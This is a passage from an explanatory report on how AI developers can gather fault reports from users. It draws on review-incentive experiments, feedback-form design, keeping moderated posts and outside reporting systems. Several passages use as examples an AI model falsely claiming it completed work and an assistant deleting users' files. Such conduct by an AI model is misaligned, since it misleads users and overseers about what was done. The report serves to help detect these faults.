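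### Groups whose posts have all disappeared

Every kind of weighting needs at least one report from each group it corrects for. Suppose 3% of a model's users write in Urdu, and a forum's bot hides everything they post. The researcher knows the group's size but has no reports from it, so weighting can't produce an estimate for those users.

Statistical software may still produce a number for such a group. The models that Morandi and Viswanathan tested treat topics as broadly similar, so they pull the estimate for a topic with few ratings towards the overall average, and would estimate a topic with no ratings almost entirely from the others. This is sensible if the missing group resembles everyone else. But if 20% of Urdu speakers encounter a dangerous fault and 1% of other users do, the estimate for Urdu speakers would be about 1%. The estimate for all users would be 1% instead of the true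 1.6%, and would be unlikely to look suspicious.

Dropping answers that did not fit a topic could do similar damage. It removed almost half of the data in the test, and in real use it might remove the strangest conversations, which a safety team would particularly want to read.

The same problem arises when moderators delete every report of one fault, even if the people who wrote them belong to well-represented groups. The remaining posts may have the right mix of topics and of users' ages and countries, but include none from anyone who encountered the fault. A developer that kept the deleted posts can restore them before calculating any weights. Otherwise it would have to look for the fault in its logs or ask users directly.

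## Designing feedback channels that lose less

Calculation can't recover reports that nobody wrote or that moderators permanently deleted, so a developer that wants such reports has to change how it collects them. Marketplaces and review sites have tested some possible changes in large experiments, none of which involved an AI model. The results are good evidence of who responds to a request for feedback, but weaker evidence of whether anyone makes better decisions afterwards.

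### Asking users, and paying them to answer

Airbnb tried to reduce self-selection by paying for reviews from guests who would not otherwise have written one. From April 2014 to May 2016, it emailed a reminder to guests who had stayed at a listing with no reviews and hadn't reviewed it within eight or nine days. For a random half of about 655,000 listings, the email also offered a $25 coupon in return for a review. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) found that the coupon raised the share of guests who wrote a review from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars.

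Airbnb chose the two groups at random, so subtracting one group's reviews from the other's gives the ratings of the people who wrote a review only because of the coupon.

| Stars | Reviews without the coupon | Extra reviews the coupon produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| 5 | 62.9% | 48.8% |

The extra reviews averaged about 4.3 stars. Most still came from satisfied guests, but a smaller share gave five stars and almost twice the share gave three. One-star reviews rose by about half, as did reviews overall, and having more of them would help a safety team detect problems. But even in the coupon group, stays that had led to a complaint to Airbnb were less likely to get a review than other stays, so many of the worst experiences still went unreviewed.

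The extra reviews brought little benefit to Airbnb or its customers. Over the next 120 days, listings in the coupon group received about 1% more bookings, but the stays were shorter, and neither total nights nor revenue changed detectably. Complaints did not fall. Guests who later stayed at these listings booked about 1.4% fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year than guests in the comparison group, which suggests they were slightly less satisfied.

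Fradkin and Holtz think the coupon made little difference partly because most listings soon got a review anyway. The median wait for a first review was only six days longer without the coupon. Airbnb also showed no average rating until a listing had three ratings, and then rounded it to the nearest half star, so one more rating rarely changed what guests saw. Neither reason applies to a rare fault in an AI model. Its first report may take months to arrive, and an engineer can read that report instead of a rounded average. But paying for more reports of a crash that hundreds of users have already described would probably make little difference either.

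The researchers' best guess is that the coupons cost about $250,000, or roughly $6 for each extra review. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, a Platform Papers blog post about the research, advises companies to judge such schemes by the number and quality of later transactions. An AI developer that offers incentives for feedback could check whether they help it confirm faults sooner.

A request can also work without payment. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) studied a hotel group that sent guests a private satisfaction survey and then invited a random quarter of those who completed it to post a public review. The table shows the chances of posting implied by Karaman's estimates.

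| Private rating of the stay | Posted without an invitation | Posted with an invitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 10 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 out of 10 | 0.2% | 37% |

The angriest guests were more than six times as likely to post as guests with a moderate opinion when hotels didn't invite them to, but only 1.6 times as likely when hotels did. Invitations therefore made the spread of public ratings much more representative, but not the average. Guests' private ratings averaged 4.41 out of 5, and Karaman estimated that public ratings would average 4.51 if the hotels invited everyone and 4.49 if they invited nobody. Very satisfied guests, the largest group, were over-represented either way. Only about 2% of guests answered the private survey, so even the private ratings came from an unusual minority.

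The hotel group's requests may also have drawn complaints away from an independent site. In January 2014 the group tested the invitations for a week at randomly chosen hotels. Over the next 120 days, those hotels received 48% fewer one-star reviews on TripAdvisor than Karaman would have expected without the test, while the number of other ratings did not change significantly. The estimate is imprecise because it implies only about 27 one-star reviews instead of about 50. Still, a developer that asks for feedback privately could learn of more bad experiences while people who rely on Reddit learn of fewer. The developer could limit this damage by publishing regular counts of what users report.

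On Glassdoor, where employees review their employers, visitors who have read three items must write a review to keep reading. In *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, Marinescu, Klein and colleagues compared these required reviews with voluntary ones in a sample of 188,623. Voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. The difference was large enough to change how industries ranked, with consulting above advertising and marketing in the required reviews but below it in the voluntary ones. The size of the reward and the wording of the request also matter.

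Marinescu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 639 online workers, who earned 20 cents for taking part. Of those free to refuse, 67% agreed to review their employer for no extra pay and 84% agreed for an extra 15 cents, but an extra 5 cents made no difference. With a message saying that a review would help others, 82% agreed, although chance could explain this increase. The same message lowered the ratings given by people who had to write a review, so it changed what people said. A developer that asks users to "help us keep AI safe" should expect the same problem, and should keep the wording constant if it wants to track how feedback changes over time.

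Users tire of surveys they see often. *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems*, a study of four online retailers, recommends inviting a random sample of verified buyers, which also limits how often each person is asked. The share of people invited can vary between groups. Choi, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter for Sales*, point out that firms aim their requests at reviewers although the benefits go to later buyers. An AI developer could invite more people who use a new version or a language that its forum hardly covers, then weight their answers to correct for the oversampling.

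### Hiding earlier feedback

In July 2014 Airbnb stopped showing hosts and guests each other's reviews until both had written one or 14 days had passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that this change led to more reviews, less retaliation and lower ratings. But it did not reduce adverse selection, where poor-quality hosts or guests do business because others can't identify them. As with the coupons, Airbnb got more candid feedback without a measurable improvement in the market.

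An AI model doesn't review its users, so a developer's forum would hide feedback for a different reason: to make users' accounts more independent. The forum could ask users to describe a fault before showing them similar threads. It could then add each report to an existing thread, as long as it kept the original text and time. However, staff would have more near-identical reports to read.

Hiding earlier ratings won't necessarily make the average more accurate. In Karaman's study, guests who posted without an invitation saw the hotel's current average and tended to move their own rating towards it. This made the spread of public ratings more representative by moderating the extreme opinions of the people who chose to post.

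### A report button that people can understand

Users who want to report a harmful answer may not realise that the thumbs-down button is meant for this. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 products for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a collaboration between eBay and researchers in Berkeley. Eight had no way to give feedback on their AI features. The researchers analysed the other 32, asked 24 eBay employees to assess a selection of them, and tested a prototype form with 13 eBay users.

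All the existing forms had options for problems such as irrelevant or inaccurate answers, but only some had options for harm, bias or offensive content. Some of those forms put the latter options in a submenu or a separate reporting system. Other forms used labels few users would understand, such as "overactive refusal". Some products accepted feedback on their website but not in their mobile app.

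The 13 users readily pressed thumbs-down when the researchers described an unhelpful answer. When the problem was more serious, some took the thumbs for a simple vote and searched the menus for a way to report it instead. The users mostly understood "unsafe" as physical danger and doubted that they could judge whether an answer broke copyright or privacy law.

Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and adding a separate "Report a problem" option, with a short list of issues and space for details. They also recommend merging categories that users confused. Users can choose "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue", for instance, without legal expertise. Merging categories makes reporting easier but gives the safety team less precise data, so staff would have to sort the reports again. A coding assistant would also need specific options, such as "Said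 it did something it hadn't".

Privacy is a reasonable objection to collecting more detail. Most of the products did not explain what data they would send with the feedback or who would read it. Only two of the 13 users realised that a form might send information they had not entered, such as their location. When the researchers offered users a switch to withhold their identity, some liked it, others doubted it would work, and a few wanted eBay to know who they were so that it could reply. A developer could show users exactly what it will send and let them delete parts of it, but every extra step will make some of them give up.

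The study is good evidence of what confuses people, but not of how many more reports a better form would produce. The participants were imagining problems, were aged 36 to 70, and received $50 each. A developer could measure the effect of a better form by showing different forms to random groups of users and counting the confirmed faults reported through each.

### Keeping the posts that moderators remove

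European drug companies already have to check the forums they run for suspected side effects. The European Medicines Agency's guidance on drug safety covers all digital media that they own, pay for or control. They must check often enough to meet the usual reporting deadlines, which run from the day the user posted and are 15 days for serious side effects. A similar rule for AI would cover a developer's own forum and Discord server, but not Reddit.

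Searching the rest of the internet has been less useful for drug safety. WEB-RADR, a European project that ended in 2017, tested whether posts on sites such as Facebook and Twitter could reveal side effects. Its researchers advised against using general social media for broad statistical searches but saw possible uses in narrower areas such as drug abuse and pregnancy. Drug regulators, however, already had large databases of reports from doctors and patients. People outside AI companies have nothing comparable, so even a noisy source may be more useful to them.

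To avoid losing reports through moderation, a developer could set its forum software to copy each post to the safety team just before a moderator or bot hides it. Safety staff would then judge whether the post described a fault, regardless of which forum rule it broke. Copying would not noticeably delay the removal of spam, personal details and other material that moderators are right to remove.

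The software could also log who or what removed the post, when, under which rule, and whether the safety team had read it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies that host users' posts to give those users a reason for most removals, and platforms above a certain size must send their reasons to a public database. A log with a category for "fault report, removed for another reason" would let a developer count how many fault reports it removes under its own rules.

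Software can set aside obvious spam so that the safety team spends less time reading removed posts, and staff can check a small random sample of that spam for mistakes. If moderators remove 200 other posts a month and each takes three minutes to read, reading them all takes ten hours a month.

Dangerous posts need more care, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to an attacker. Only a few trained people should be able to open them, and the public log should contain a category and case number instead of the text. The software should mask passwords and API keys before anyone reads a post, and delete personal information once investigators no longer need it. These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it, since each additional copy could be stolen.

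Outsiders have no reason to trust a log that only the developer can check, so an independent auditor should read a random sample of the removed posts. Suppose moderators remove 600 non-spam posts in three months, and six of them report serious faults that the safety team never saw. An auditor who reads a random half of the 600 has a more than 98% chance of finding at least one of the six. The auditor would also need to check that the log is complete, for example by saving copies of the public forum at random times and looking in the log for every post that later disappears.

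### Reporting to someone other than the developer

Some people will report a problem only to an organisation that can't punish them. In 1975, the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, set up a programme for pilots and others to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. A year later it had NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, receive the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it has learned. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

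Someone who discovers a jailbreak by trying it is in a similar position to the pilot, because the developer may ban them for it. A promise not to punish people who report in good faith would give them a reason to come forward. Most users have no licence or account at risk, though, so this promise would not persuade them to report. It also wouldn't help an employee who mainly fears their own employer.

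*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader system for AI. People would report bad experiences with a particular model or product, and the organisation running the system would look for patterns and act when it found one. People affected by someone else's use of the model could report too, including users' friends and families.

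Dai and colleagues compare two American systems to show why it matters to look for patterns across reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks to the banks, which have to respond. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from studying them together. The US vaccine safety system, by contrast, looks for side effects that people report unusually often. When COVID-19 vaccines appeared to cause heart inflammation, researchers used the system's reports to work out that the risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex earlier would have identified this group sooner.

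An AI developer that answers each complaint separately could miss patterns, even if every user gets a polite and helpful reply. If an assistant deleted ten people's files, support staff might refund them all without anyone noticing that all ten used the same version.

Choosing who runs the system involves a trade-off. The developer knows when it changed a model and can fix or withdraw the model, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outside body can publish what it finds but has only the information people send it. A large customer falls between the two. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collected clinicians' reports about an AI tool for writing medical notes. The hospital system did not own the tool, but it could tell the supplier about errors and change how its staff used the tool.

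Outside projects also run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay, which no longer exists. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) is more optimistic, and argues that governments could start small, work with partners and expand a reporting system over time without creating a large new agency. That seems plausible for collecting reports, but investigating them takes specialists, who would have to be paid every year.

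People may also try to manipulate the feedback. *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of research, warns that collecting more reviews can increase fake ones and that strict checks on reviewers can worsen selection bias. A developer could ease this conflict by adding a digital signature to any conversation a user exports. An outside body could then confirm that the conversation was genuine without telling the developer who had reported it. The body would still have to accept unsigned reports from people who had never used the model.

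Even established reporting systems miss most of what they are meant to record. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of how many drug side effects go unreported and found a median of 94%. Drug safety reporting has had decades of practice, trained reporters and legal duties on companies, so a new system for AI is unlikely to do better.

### A minimum design for a mid-sized developer

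Take an invented example in which a developer has two million monthly users and a forum with 4,000 posts a month. Moderators remove 600 posts, 400 of which are spam. The developer could combine the cheapest of these measures as follows.

| Measure | Loss it is meant to reduce | Reports to read each month | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations to 20,000 random users | People who never post | 120 | 20 hours |
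| A "Report a problem" button with safety options | Reports that go to the wrong team | 300 | 25 hours |
| A safety queue for removed posts | Moderation | 200, plus 40 samples of spam | 11 hours |
| An outside partner, such as a university | Fear of the developer, and harm to non-users | 30 | 10 hours |

The total is 66 hours a month, less than half of one full-time job. The developer would also have to pay the partner and an auditor. Every three months, the auditor would read half of the removed posts that weren't spam.

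At this rate, the average user would receive an invitation about once every eight years, so survey fatigue would hardly matter. The invitations would also be hard to manipulate. Someone with 100 fake accounts could expect only one invitation a month, whereas on the forum all 100 accounts could post on the same day.

The invitation would ask whether the assistant had recently claimed to do something it hadn't done. If 10% of the 20,000 people answer and 6% of them say yes, the safety team has 120 cases to investigate. But 6% may be a poor estimate for all users, since people who had noticed a problem were probably keener to answer. The developer could therefore offer $10 to a random 500 of the people who ignored the invitation. If 300 of them respond and six say yes, the rate in this group is 2%. The estimate for everyone is then

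0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.4%

The payments would cost $3,000. Because the 2% comes from only six people, the overall figure could plausibly be between about 1.3% and 4.5%. The estimate also assumes that the 200 people who ignored both requests resemble the 300 who accepted the money, which the Airbnb experiment gives some reason to doubt. Even so, this method gives a much better estimate than the forum does.

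The effect on detection depends on the five steps between a user's screen and the safety team. In the earlier example, a false claim of success had a 10% chance of being noticed, and only about 9 in every 10,000 such claims reached the team. Suppose the new design doubles the chance that a user who notices the fault reports it, from 10% to 20%. Clearer options raise the chance of choosing a suitable channel from 50% to 80%, the queue saves every post that moderators remove, and 80% of reports now reach the safety team instead of 30%. The result is

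0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.0128

The team would receive about 128 reports for every 10,000 false claims, 14 times as many as before. It would have a 95% chance of hearing about the fault once about 230 people had encountered it, instead of 3,300. Almost 99% of false claims would still go unreported, mainly because nine users in ten never notice them. The developer would have to look for those in its logs.
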